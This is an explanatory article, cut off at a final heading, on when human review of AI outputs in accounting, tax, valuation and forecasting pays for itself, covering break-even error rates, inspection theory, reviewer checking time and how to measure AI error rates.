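# Weighing undetected AI errors against the cost of human review in financial processes

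## AI in financial work and the two costs being compared

Accountants, lenders, tax advisers and company finance teams use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare tax returns, value property, forecast sales and keep books. Some of the output is wrong. People can look for the mistakes before they do harm, but their time costs money, so every organisation that uses AI for this work has to decide how much of the output to check. To decide, it has to compare the expected loss from undetected mistakes with the cost of looking for them.

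In a hypothetical example with illustrative figures, a small accountancy practice in England uses software to draft a landlord's tax return from bank statements and receipts. A qualified colleague could review the draft for £60, or the practice could file it without review. The software has treated a £9,000 extension to the house as a repair and deducted it from the rent, which UK tax rules do not allow. If the practice files the draft unchanged, the landlord underpays by £3,600 at a tax rate of 40%. Two years later, the tax authority notices the error. Interest, a penalty and the afternoon the practice spends correcting the return add up to £1,000. This total excludes the £3,600, which the landlord owed from the start.

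Paying £60 for a review would have been worthwhile on the landlord's return, but the practice has to choose before it knows which drafts are wrong. If it files 400 returns a year, reviewing them all costs £24,000. If ten of them contain a mistake like the landlord's, a reviewer who catches every mistake saves only £10,000. If fifty do, the same reviewer could save £50,000. Whether review is worth paying for, and on which returns, depends on whether the returns go wrong more often than the break-even error rate, at which a review costs exactly as much as the loss it prevents on average.

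An *undetected error* is a mistake that is still in an AI output when someone uses, files, pays or books it. *Human review* means a person checking an AI output before it takes effect, or soon after. This excludes an audit eighteen months later and a software rule that compares two totals. It also excludes a manager's approval of the AI system before it goes live, because the manager hasn't checked the outputs the system later produces.

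### What the AI does and how it goes wrong

In bookkeeping, AI software reads invoices and receipts, assigns each one to an account and matches payments to bills. Typical mistakes are small, such as an invoice entered twice, a misread amount or a laptop booked as stationery. Someone with the document can usually tell within a minute whether the entry is right.

Tax work starts from the books, but the software must also decide which box of the return each item belongs in and whether the law allows each deduction, so it can copy every figure correctly and still get the return wrong. A false deduction may prompt a letter from the tax authority, but a missed one makes the client pay too much tax and may never be discovered, because the authority has little reason to write to anyone about it.

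A valuation is an estimate of what a house, machine or company would sell for, generally based on the prices of similar assets. Errors are harder to define here because almost no estimate matches the eventual price exactly. An organisation has to set a tolerance, such as 10% either way, and count anything outside it as wrong. A valuation can also contain simple mistakes, such as when the software reads a floor area in square feet as square metres.

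Forecasts are the hardest to check because no correct answer exists yet when someone relies on them. A sound sales forecast can miss because of an unforeseeable strike, and one that counts a month twice can be right by luck. A reviewer can check the inputs and the reasoning, but the outcome is usually known only after the company has hired the staff or bought the stock.

The *error rate*, meaning the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, measures something different in each kind of work. Even in bookkeeping, it needs a unit. If an invoice has twenty fields and the software misreads one, the error rate on that invoice is 5% per field and 100% per document. A supplier who advertises "95% accuracy" could be describing an excellent product or a useless one, depending on the unit.

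### What goes on each side

What an undetected error costs on average is the *loss per error*. It has several components:

- Correction. Somebody has to find the mistake, reverse the entry or refile the return, and explain it to the client.
- Penalties and interest, where the output went to a tax authority or a regulator.
- Wrong payments. A supplier who receives the same money twice may send half of it back, while the deadline for claiming a missed deduction may have passed. Only what nobody recovers is a loss, plus the cost of chasing it.
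- Bad decisions. A lender who relies on an inflated valuation lends too much against the house, and a retailer who relies on an inflated forecast fills a warehouse. These losses can dwarf everything else in the list. They are also the hardest to trace, because the decision usually had other causes too.
- Delay in discovery, which makes the other items bigger. Interest runs, other people build further work on the wrong figure, and a rule that the software misapplied in March it will still be misapplying in September.

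The most obvious cost of human review is staff time, which is easy to underestimate. Besides reading the output, reviewers have to open the file, find the evidence and write up what was wrong. Reviewers also tend to be more senior than the people who used to prepare the work, so their hours cost more.

Human review also causes delays. An early-payment discount can lapse while a batch of invoices waits for review, and a cash forecast that waits a week for approval is a week out of date when the treasurer sees it.

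The cost that organisations most easily forget is that reviewers sometimes change a correct output into a wrong one. A reviewer who strikes out a valid deduction creates an error that *automatic acceptance* (using an AI output without a person checking it first) would have avoided. Only observing accountants at work can show how often this happens and how many real mistakes reviewers catch.

### The checks that finance already had

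Even before AI, finance departments assumed that people make mistakes and built layers of checking to catch them. In an accountancy practice, one person prepares a return and a more experienced one reviews it. Many organisations require two people to approve any payment above a set amount, partly to catch mistakes and partly to make theft harder.

In reconciliation, a bookkeeper doesn't reread the work but compares it with a record that someone else keeps, most often the bank's. If the ledger shows 212 payments in June and the bank statement shows 213, a payment is missing from the ledger. Reconciliation is cheap and very reliably catches errors that make the two records disagree, but it misses errors that leave them in agreement. A laptop booked as stationery still matches the bank statement to the penny, as does the landlord's extension.

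Checking everything with equal care would cost too much, so finance focuses its checks using *materiality*, the size above which an error in financial information would be expected to change a user's decision. An auditor might start from 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, a common rule of thumb that auditors adjust. For a hypothetical company with a profit of £2 million, an error of £100,000 would then matter and one of £300 by itself would not. Some errors matter at any size, such as one that turns a small loss into a small profit. Materiality in this sense also applies only to financial statements. An error too small to sway an investor can still bring a penalty on a tax return, so an organisation can't simply apply its audit threshold to everything its AI produces.

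Two more measures describe how well any of these checks works. The *detection rate* is the share of existing errors that a review finds and corrects. The *residual error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong after review. Suppose the software processes 1,000 invoices and gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 4%. If a reviewer finds and corrects 30 of them, the detection rate is 75% and the ten remaining errors make a residual error rate of 1%. If the reviewer also introduces errors into five correct invoices, the detection rate is still 75%, but the residual error rate rises to 1.5%. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will miss the ones they introduce.

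### Why cheap output makes review the main expense

Go back to the landlord's return and suppose that, before the software arrived, a junior accountant spent three hours on it at £50 an hour. With the £60 review on top, the return cost £210, and review made up 29% of that. Now the software drafts the return for £5. The review still costs £60, but it has become 92% of a £65 bill. (All illustrative.)

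Whether to drop the human review depends on whether the loss it prevents is larger or smaller than the £60 it costs under either arrangement. The review's share of the total bill is irrelevant, even though a manager who wants further savings has almost nothing else left to cut.

AI does change how many people look at each file and how much work there is to review. The junior accountant was also a check, because someone who spends three hours with a landlord's receipts may well wonder why a "repair" came with an architect's invoice. If software replaces her, the reviewer becomes the only person who looks at the file. And when a forecast costs almost nothing, a company that used to make one a month can make one every morning, but its reviewers have no more time to check them.

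Banks and insurers have already complained about this squeeze, at three roundtables that the Bank of England held in late 2025 with firms it regulates. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records several participants as saying that their traditional way of validating models could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. (Generative AI produces text, code or figures on request; agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal.) Participants also thought that agents cast doubt on the idea of a "human in the loop", a person who stands between the system and its effects. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around outcomes. These firms would save money from lighter checking, so their views deserve some discount, but the arithmetic behind them is sound enough.

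An organisation chooses an *oversight level*, which is a rule for which AI outputs people check, who checks them, when and how thoroughly. The rule can treat outputs differently. It can use *deferral*, in which the AI passes a case to a person who does or decides it. It can also use the *confidence score* that many systems attach to an output, which is the system's own estimate of the probability that the output is right. This score is a safe guide only if it has *calibration*, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

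### How much AI already runs without approval

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published the newest official UK figures on 26 October 2026 in their survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions both changed between the last two rounds. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain.

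The kind of AI in use has also changed. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17% of use cases in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In the 2026 round, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems.

For the question of human review, the useful part is what firms let their agents do. The 105 firms that completed the full survey gave these answers, and a firm could appear in more than one row:

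| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
| --- | --- |
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 46% is probably more relevant to undetected errors than the 2% that press coverage has tended to lead with. An agent that works within predefined rules can act before anyone has looked at the particular case, so a wrong entry that satisfies the rules goes through. Firms are more cautious about the most sensitive steps. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expect to within a year.

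These figures are all shares of firms and can't be converted into shares of outputs. A bank with one rule-bound agent that files expense claims counts the same as a bank with fifty agents. The 2024 survey counted use cases instead. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of use cases had some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% matches the 2% figure for firms only by coincidence, so the match is not evidence that nothing has changed. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes firms as shifting from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

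Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that firms widely reported human approval and review before a system goes live, but much less often reported monitoring it afterwards. According to DIGIT, around half of the full-survey firms reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic review. A firm that doesn't monitor its system doesn't know its current error rate, so it can't tell whether its reviewers are worth their cost. The problem is worse for systems bought from outside suppliers, which account for 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rate "highly material" (meaning important to the firm, not material in the accounting sense). Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms rely on deep technical understanding for the systems they build themselves, but only 24% do for systems from outside suppliers.

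Other surveys give very different adoption rates, mostly because they ask different firms or define terms differently. A UK government survey from early 2025 found that just 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI, when the Bank and the FCA's latest figure was 75%. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* links the gap to firm size, since larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The Bank and FCA survey shows a similar imbalance, with ten respondents owning 43% of all the AI systems reported. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* puts adoption among the financial firms it surveyed at 81%, with 40% at an advanced stage.

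The figures differ most on autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The Bank and the FCA's figure for broad autonomy is 2%. The gap is probably due to the Alliance's use of "autonomy" to include agents that act within fixed rules or need approval for some steps, which the Bank and the FCA count separately.

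None of these samples matches the landlord's accountant well. They consist of banks, insurers, investment firms and similar companies, and a furniture manufacturer's finance department may be well ahead of them or well behind.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission said that it would not require human approval of each AI output or action, and that controls should be in proportion to what an application has authority to do and the harm it could cause. Firms therefore have to decide where approval is worth the cost. The Commission surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% already used AI agents and another 25% were running pilots.

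## When a human check pays, and how long it should last

The accountancy practice with 400 landlords' returns breaks even on reviewing them all when 24 drafts are wrong, because 24 losses of £1,000 equal the £24,000 cost of the reviews. This holds only if the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches four in five, 30 drafts must be wrong for the reviews to prevent 24 losses, so the break-even error rate rises from 6% to 7.5%.

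For any kind of work, a review pays when

> error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the review

The break-even error rate is the cost of a review divided by (detection rate × loss per error). For example, if a review costs $40, each error loses $2,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, reviewing a wrong output saves $1,600 on average. The break-even rate is then $40 ÷ $1,600, or 2.5%. When 4% of outputs are wrong, the $40 review prevents an average of $64 in losses, compared with only $16 when 1% are wrong.

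The break-even estimate is only as reliable as its least certain input, which is usually the loss per error. If an organisation can only place that loss between $200 and $20,000, its break-even error rate could be anywhere from 25% down to 0.25%. That range is too wide to show whether a human check pays for most AI systems it might buy.

### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

Correcting an error takes time even when the reviewer finds it straight away. If the correction costs $100, catching the error saves $1,900 instead of $2,000, and the break-even error rate rises slightly to 2.6%.

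Wrong changes to correct outputs matter more, because most outputs are correct. Suppose the same reviewer turns 0.5% of correct outputs into wrong ones, and these mistakes also cost $2,000 each. That adds almost $10 to the cost of every review. Suppose also that waiting for the review costs $5 per output in lost discounts or stale figures. Leaving the correction cost aside, a review now pays when

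> error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the review + cost of delay + (1 − error rate) × rate of wrong changes × loss per error

With these figures the break-even error rate is about 3.4%, more than a third higher than before.

As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce one by changing a correct output. At an error rate of 0.5%, this reviewer removes 0.4 percentage points of error and adds 0.5, so the review makes the outputs slightly worse. Below an error rate of about 0.6%, the review would do harm even if it were free.

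### Using the residual error rate instead

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, arrives at a rule that looks different. The paper is an independent researcher's preprint from November 2026 and contains theory but no measurements. It compares two expected losses for a single field, such as the total on an invoice. Accepting the AI's value costs the probability that it is wrong times the loss. Reviewing it costs the review itself, plus the residual error rate times the loss. Review is therefore cheaper when

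> probability of being correct < 1 − residual error rate − review cost ÷ loss

In the $40 example, review costs 2% of the loss from an error. If 10% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. Subtracting both figures from 100% gives a threshold of 96%, and review is worth its cost when the AI's accuracy is below that. The AI is right only 90% of the time, so the organisation should review.

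This is the first rule in another form. If reviewers introduce no mistakes, the residual error rate is the error rate × (1 − detection rate), and Lonkar's inequality reduces to error rate × detection rate × loss > cost. One practical advantage of his form is that a residual error rate an organisation measures on its own reviewed outputs already includes the mistakes its reviewers introduced, so the formula needs no extra term for them. Lonkar still wants organisations to record those unnecessary changes separately from the errors reviewers catch and those they miss.

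The form can also mislead, because it makes the residual error rate look like a fixed property of the reviewer, when the rate depends on how many errors the reviewer receives. If the organisation measures a residual rate of 2% while the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and keeps using that figure, its threshold stays at 96%. It will therefore stop reviewing when a new model brings the AI's error rate down to 3%. But the same reviewer would now leave only 0.6% of outputs wrong, which puts the true threshold at 97.4%, above the new model's 97% accuracy. The organisation has cancelled reviews that cost $40 each and prevented $48 of losses. At an AI error rate of 1%, the old 2% figure would absurdly imply that review doubles the number of errors.

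Lonkar also notes that for some fields, no error rate justifies a review. If correcting a wrong invoice description costs $30 and a review costs $40, the organisation should accept the AI's version even when it is always wrong, or stop using the AI for that field. A wrong payable total on the same invoice could easily justify the $40 review, so using one confidence threshold for every field is hard to defend.

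### Check everything or check nothing

If nobody can tell in advance which outputs are more likely to be wrong, reviewing half of them costs half as much as reviewing them all and prevents half as much loss. If reviewing one output pays, reviewing the next does too, so the cheapest policy is to review either all of them or none.

Manufacturers have had this result for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) sets it out for factories that buy parts in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*. Testing a part on arrival costs k₁. Fitting a bad part untested costs k₂, the price of taking the finished product apart, repairing it and testing it again. The factory should test no parts if the fraction that are bad is below k₁/k₂, and every part if it is above. This is the first rule with a detection rate of 100%.

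One of his clients, a television manufacturer, was testing every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. It found one or two bad circuits in every ten thousand, or about 0.015%. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the production line cost 100 times as much as testing one, so testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. Instead, the manufacturer lost nearly 30 cents per circuit. With 60 circuits in a set, that came to almost 10% of the cost of making a television.

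Deming's example from finance supports checking everything less strongly than he suggests. In one section of a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, which puts the break-even at one error in 2,000 transactions. The section made at least one error in 1,000, so Deming recommends checking every transaction. He adds that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best, but he leaves this out of the formula. A detection rate of 50% moves the break-even to one in 1,000, so at the lowest error rate he allows for, checking everything only just pays for itself. He prefers to have two people do the work separately and a machine compare the results, which takes more labour but doesn't rely on somebody noticing a mistake while reading.

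Deming limits the rule to one kind of part at a time and requires the supplier to replace bad parts. The factory must also test every finished product before it leaves the plant, and the part must make that test fail whenever it is bad, and only then.

AI outputs in finance often don't meet the conditions about the final test. Nobody runs a final test on a set of books that would expose a laptop booked as stationery. The loss per error is then whatever the mistake causes once the output is in use, rather than the cost of a repair inside the factory. Deming concedes that his formula is weak in this case. He writes that once a product has reached the customer, the repair is only a small part of the loss, and nobody can estimate the business that an unhappy customer takes elsewhere.

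He also shows how quickly small error rates add up in a product with many parts. If one weld in 2,100 fails and a car boot has 70 welds, about one boot in 30 leaks. Likewise, if a tax return has 70 entries and one entry in 2,100 is wrong, about one return in 30 contains an error. An organisation that reviews whole returns but puts the error rate per entry into the formula will conclude that review is a waste of money when it may well be worth the cost.

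### The error rate has to be predictable

The all-or-none rule also requires the factory to know which side of the break-even it is on, for future parts as well as past ones. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) has the factory plot its results on a control chart, with limits calculated from the process's own output. A point outside the limits signals that something specific has changed. When only random variation remains, the process is in *statistical control*, and the factory can predict its quality and costs. Otherwise, a manufacturer "can make no rational prediction about his product and costs". Deming stresses that manufacturing processes don't reach this state by themselves, and that people have to remove the specific causes one at a time.

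When a process is under statistical control, a sample from a batch contains no information about the rest. If each draft return independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, finding eight bad ones in the first hundred doesn't change the odds on the next. So checking a few, then checking the rest if the few look bad, is no better than the all-or-none rule.

When quality swings widely and unpredictably around the break-even, which Deming calls a state of chaos, samples do become informative, because a bad sample probably comes from a bad batch. He suggests either inspecting everything or using rules that Joyce Orsini worked out in a 1982 dissertation. Under these rules, the reviewer checks everything if a missed error costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the reviewer checks 200 items from each batch and accepts the rest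 only if all 200 are good. The $40 review and the $2,000 loss have a ratio of 50, which falls in the middle range. The landlord's accountant, with a ratio of about 17, is also in that range, but a sample of 200 would be half of that practice's returns for the year.

AI software is most likely to go out of statistical control when it is updated. When a supplier replaces the model behind a bookkeeping product, it is like a factory getting its parts from a new source, and the old error rate may no longer apply. Deming advises factories with two suppliers to keep separate records for each, and the same logic would apply to each version of a model. He also warns against choosing "no inspection" out of ignorance. A factory that doesn't test its parts should still look at incoming material regularly, even if it skips some batches.

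### How long to look

The analysis so far assumes that a review takes a fixed amount of work and has a fixed detection rate. But reviewers can spend two minutes or an hour on a draft, and they find more errors in an hour. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks how long they should spend. The paper is an October 2026 preprint, also by an independent researcher, and its answer comes from a mathematical model rather than from observing reviewers.

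The model treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is

> 1 − e^(−V/κ)

B. O. Koopman used the same law in a 1946 US Navy report on search. With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of the errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen, with fewer found in each successive minute. An error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to fix. A missed error takes up c minutes later, usually of someone else's time, so each catch saves c − R minutes.

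Lijo writes q for the error rate per draft. After V minutes of checking, the share of drafts with an error still in them is q·e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds roughly 1/κ of those errors and so saves about q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ minutes. It also costs a minute, so the reviewer should stop when that saving has fallen to exactly one. Solving for V gives the optimal checking time:

> V* = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

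The threshold q† is the error rate at which the first moment of checking just covers its cost. Below that rate, the best checking time is zero. The break-even error rate is the same kind of threshold, but for the whole review rather than its first moment.

In Lijo's own example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

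| Error rate per draft | Checking time | Detection rate | Residual error rate | Average total time, including later losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 min |
| 50% | 20.4 min | 98% | 0.85% | 30.4 min |

Without any checking, the totals in the last two rows would be 30 and 300 minutes.

The surprising column is the residual error rate. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time is ten times better than one that is wrong 50% of the time, yet the finished work contains just as many errors. The reviewer stops when the share of drafts with an error still in them is down to 0.85%, and a worse model only makes the route to that point longer. So while the error rate stays above the threshold, a better model makes the work faster but not cleaner. The switch from 50% to 5% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft. The finished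 work gets cleaner only once the model's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking altogether. (Proving that it has dropped that far takes hundreds of checked drafts.)

In Lijo's model, the residual error rate stays fixed as the AI improves only because the review gets shorter and cheaper at the same time. An organisation that keeps its review the same length as the AI improves therefore can't treat the residual error rate as fixed.

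The organisation can get cleaner work from a model that still needs checking by making errors easier to find. Suppose the software links every figure to the receipt it came from, and this halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The threshold falls to 0.42%. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer spends 6.2 minutes instead of 8.9 and leaves half as many errors behind. But where the error rate is less than about 2.8 times q†, easier checking makes the review longer, because checks that weren't worth making before now are.

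The formulas also show that, in this example, offering only a fixed-length review or none loses little time near the break-even error rate. A fixed review of 8.9 minutes breaks even at an error rate of 1.8%, so an organisation with only those two options will skip review at 1.5%. At that rate, a review of just under three minutes would still save time, but only about a minute net per draft.

### Trusting the AI too much or too little

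The reviewer decides how long to check based on a belief about the AI's error rate, which can be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 50% of the time but the reviewer believes the rate is 5%. The reviewer spends 8.9 minutes on each draft instead of 20.4, so the work looks faster, but the residual error rate is 8.5%, ten times what it should be. The extra errors cause an average loss of 45 minutes per draft. Checking takes 11.5 minutes less, so the net loss from the mistaken belief is 33.5 minutes per draft.

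In the reverse case, the AI is wrong 5% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 50% of the time. The reviewer spends 11.5 minutes on extra checking, which lowers the residual error rate to 0.085%. The errors avoided are worth 4.5 minutes, so the net loss is seven minutes.

Lijo's general formula for the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the factor by which the reviewer overrates the AI. When m is large, the loss grows roughly in proportion to m, because missed errors multiply with the misjudgment. When m is well below 1, meaning the reviewer underrates the AI, the loss grows only logarithmically as m falls, because extra checking time grows slowly and the number of errors left to miss is limited. A department that isn't sure how good its software is should therefore err on the side of underrating it.

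The formula applies only while the overconfident reviewer still checks something. If the true error rate is 5% and the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, the reviewer stops checking and the loss is 15.6 minutes per draft, even though a timesheet would show the reviewer working nine minutes faster.

### What the checking model takes for granted

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a corrected draft is right, and that nobody turns a correct output into a wrong one. In the model, the reviewer's chance of finding an error follows the exponential curve. The reviewer sets the checking time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding an error. The reviewer aims to minimise the total time everyone loses, including time other people lose later.

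The exact results depend on these assumptions. Lijo tried two other detection curves, one where the search slows down over time and one where it speeds up. Checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the residual error rate drifted. If the reviewer instead stops at the first error found, a better model lets slightly more errors through. The residual error rate is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%.

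The result on overtrust is more robust because it holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never checks for longer and never leaves fewer errors behind. In 11 of 12 simulated comparisons using the two alternative curves, the overtrusting reviewer spent less time checking and left more errors. These simulations test the algebra but don't show how accountants behave. Lijo tested some of the predictions, but on AI reviewers.

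The exponential curve is probably the weakest part for financial work, because it implies that enough time will uncover any error. A reviewer who compares an invoice total with the invoice will be certain within a minute, so the search ends much sooner than the curve implies. But a reviewer who doesn't know the difference between a repair and an improvement can look at the landlord's extension for hours without seeing anything wrong. Averaging the two into a single κ would make the first check too long and overstate the chance that the second finds the error.

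### Working backwards to the price of an error

Every formula above requires the loss per error, which many organisations don't know. Lijo therefore proposes a quantity that can be calculated without it. The *break-even defect cost* is the time that a faster way of working saves per task, divided by the number of extra errors it lets through per task. If AI saves 18 minutes per task and three more tasks in every hundred go out with an error, the break-even defect cost is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The AI saves time overall if an undetected error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A manager who can't estimate the loss per error may still be quite sure whether it is more or less than ten hours.

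The same division can be done in dollars for a single review. When 3% of outputs are wrong, dropping the $40 review saves $4,000 per hundred outputs but lets through 2.4 more errors. That saves money overall only if an error costs less than about $1,670.

Both inputs come from finished work, so the calculation doesn't depend on the exponential curve or on anyone's estimate of the detection rate. It does require an independent audit of work done with and without the AI, because people make mistakes without AI too. If the AI-assisted work is faster and has fewer errors, there is no trade-off, so no price is needed.

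Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first circulated in 2023. Management consultants worked on a task the researchers picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 averaged 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, averaged 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. The break-even defect cost is 47 to 49 minutes in both AI groups. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that, which seems unlikely once a client has acted on the advice. GPT-4 is now several generations old and the task was chosen to expose its weakness, so these break-even figures are no guide to current systems.

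### When the worker decides what to check

The reviewer in Lijo's model counts all 600 minutes lost to a missed error, even though other people may lose most of them. If the reviewer counts only 60 of those minutes, the threshold q† rises from 0.85% to 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer's best choice is then not to check at all, while the organisation would want 8.9 minutes of checking. The reviewer is responding sensibly to a loss that falls mostly on other people, although the behaviour looks exactly like overtrust to an observer.

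*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or give it to the AI, and then how much effort to put into verifying the AI's answer. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. Both the worker and the institution gain when the task succeeds and lose when it fails, but the institution has more at stake and bears only part of the worker's effort.

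The worker ends up either working by hand, using the AI and checking it, or using the AI without checking. Mixing these approaches has no advantage because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks that go to the AI, as the cost of inspection does in Deming's factory. A tiny difference in speed or in skill at spotting errors can therefore move someone from working carefully by hand to accepting whatever the AI produces.

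The paper's illustrative parameters make it possible to work through a case. Consider a fairly fast worker who succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand but is poor at spotting the AI's errors, so that checking isn't worth the effort. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| Way of working | Tasks that succeed | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
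| Unchecked AI that succeeds 65% of the time | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Unchecked AI that succeeds 70% of the time | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the weaker AI, the worker and the institution both prefer work done by hand. When the AI improves from 65% to 70%, the worker switches to it because the saved effort now outweighs the extra failures. The work gets worse and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2, even though nobody has misjudged how good the AI is.

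This result is worse than Lijo's, in which better AI may not make the work cleaner but still saves everyone time. The results differ because the worker in the table weighs success, failure and effort differently from the institution. With the institution's weights, the worker would have carried on by hand.

Huang and colleagues find that skill at spotting errors matters more than speed once AI can do the task. Workers who verify well become more valuable to the institution with AI, while fast workers who verify badly can fall below the standard they used to meet. A small increase in skill can make results worse if it makes someone confident enough to give the work to the AI but not good enough to catch its errors. More workers hand over work they should have kept when they overrate the AI, and more continue by hand when they underrate it, which reduces both the gains and the losses.

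There is little evidence from real work. To show how an institution might estimate the parameters, Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model's assumptions, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. These results fit the theory, but 38 cases from one person can't confirm it, and the researchers don't present them as a test.

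An institution can respond by giving the worker a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds. In the model, the same bonus improves some workers' choices much more than others'. The institution can also pay workers to check, which makes more of them verify and leaves fewer situations in which AI lowers the quality of the work. To do that, it must observe how much checking workers do, and a reviewer's initials on a file are poor evidence of that.

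## Measuring how often the AI is wrong

Reviewers who misjudge how accurate the AI is will check its output too little or too much. An organisation can avoid both mistakes by measuring the error rate, but it has to measure this on its own work. A supplier's accuracy figure may not apply, because it comes from the supplier's test documents, which may be sharper scans of simpler invoices from a country with different tax rules.

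### Drawing and checking the sample

The organisation draws a random sample from everything the AI produced over a given period and keeps a copy of each sampled output from before any reviewer changed it. A log of client complaints contains only the errors that clients noticed, and a hundred invoices from a quiet week in August are a poor guide to the year-end rush. The system's confidence scores can't replace the sample, because checking whether they are calibrated requires one.

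Someone then checks each output against the source documents. Lijo wants this audit to be blind, so that the auditor doesn't know whether AI helped with the work. The auditor also needs more time than an ordinary reviewer gets, because every error the auditor misses counts as a correct output. If ordinary reviewers do the audit, catch 80% of errors and find errors in 4% of the sample, the true error rate is 5%.

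Experts don't always agree on what is right. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) had three experts separately mark 1,687 points in AI-produced accounting work, and all three agreed on 89.2% of them. Lonkar treats the "right" answer as a measurement that can contain errors. He separates mistakes by the person checking from ambiguous documents, documents that contradict themselves, and unclear rules for recording a field. An organisation that lumps these together will blame the AI for problems it didn't cause, such as a smudged receipt.

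People also have to settle what counts as an error before they see any results. Lijo counts whatever the owner of the task would send back. Lonkar accepts a figure only if its currency, sign, period and company are right too, and he counts a missing figure as wrong. Spreadsheets are harder to mark. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-built workbook that added up the wrong run of quarters but still produced the expected answer, because the quarterly figures were so similar. The mistake hardly matters for a one-off question, but it does if the company will reuse the workbook next quarter.

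Severity needs its own column. Lonkar suggests five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical, based on how the organisation uses a field. A date, for example, matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. He also proves that a weighted average can rank a system higher even though it does worse on the most important field. If the payable total carries 5% of the weight, a system that gets every total wrong and everything else right scores 95%, beating a system that is right 90% of the time on every field, including the total.

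The severity of errors often changes the loss estimate more than the error rate does. Suppose an audit of 1,000 invoices finds 38 wrong account codes that cost $20 each and two wrong totals that cost $5,000 each. The wrong totals cause 93% of the loss, but their rate is also the less precisely measured of the two because the audit found only two cases. The true rate could plausibly be 0.6% instead of 0.2%, which would triple the loss from wrong totals.

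A software vendor's test of an AI model on its own books gives an idea of the work involved in measuring errors. Kurkiewicz (2026), in *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, gave GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, 59 transactions from his company's first quarter of 2026. He scored each on six criteria against books that one person had prepared and another had verified. The model's net value-added tax differed from the human-prepared return by 7 pence. However, the model received notes on circumstances that the bookkeepers had worked out for themselves, and net tax can miss errors, since recording a purchase in the wrong expense account usually doesn't change it.

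### Fields and documents

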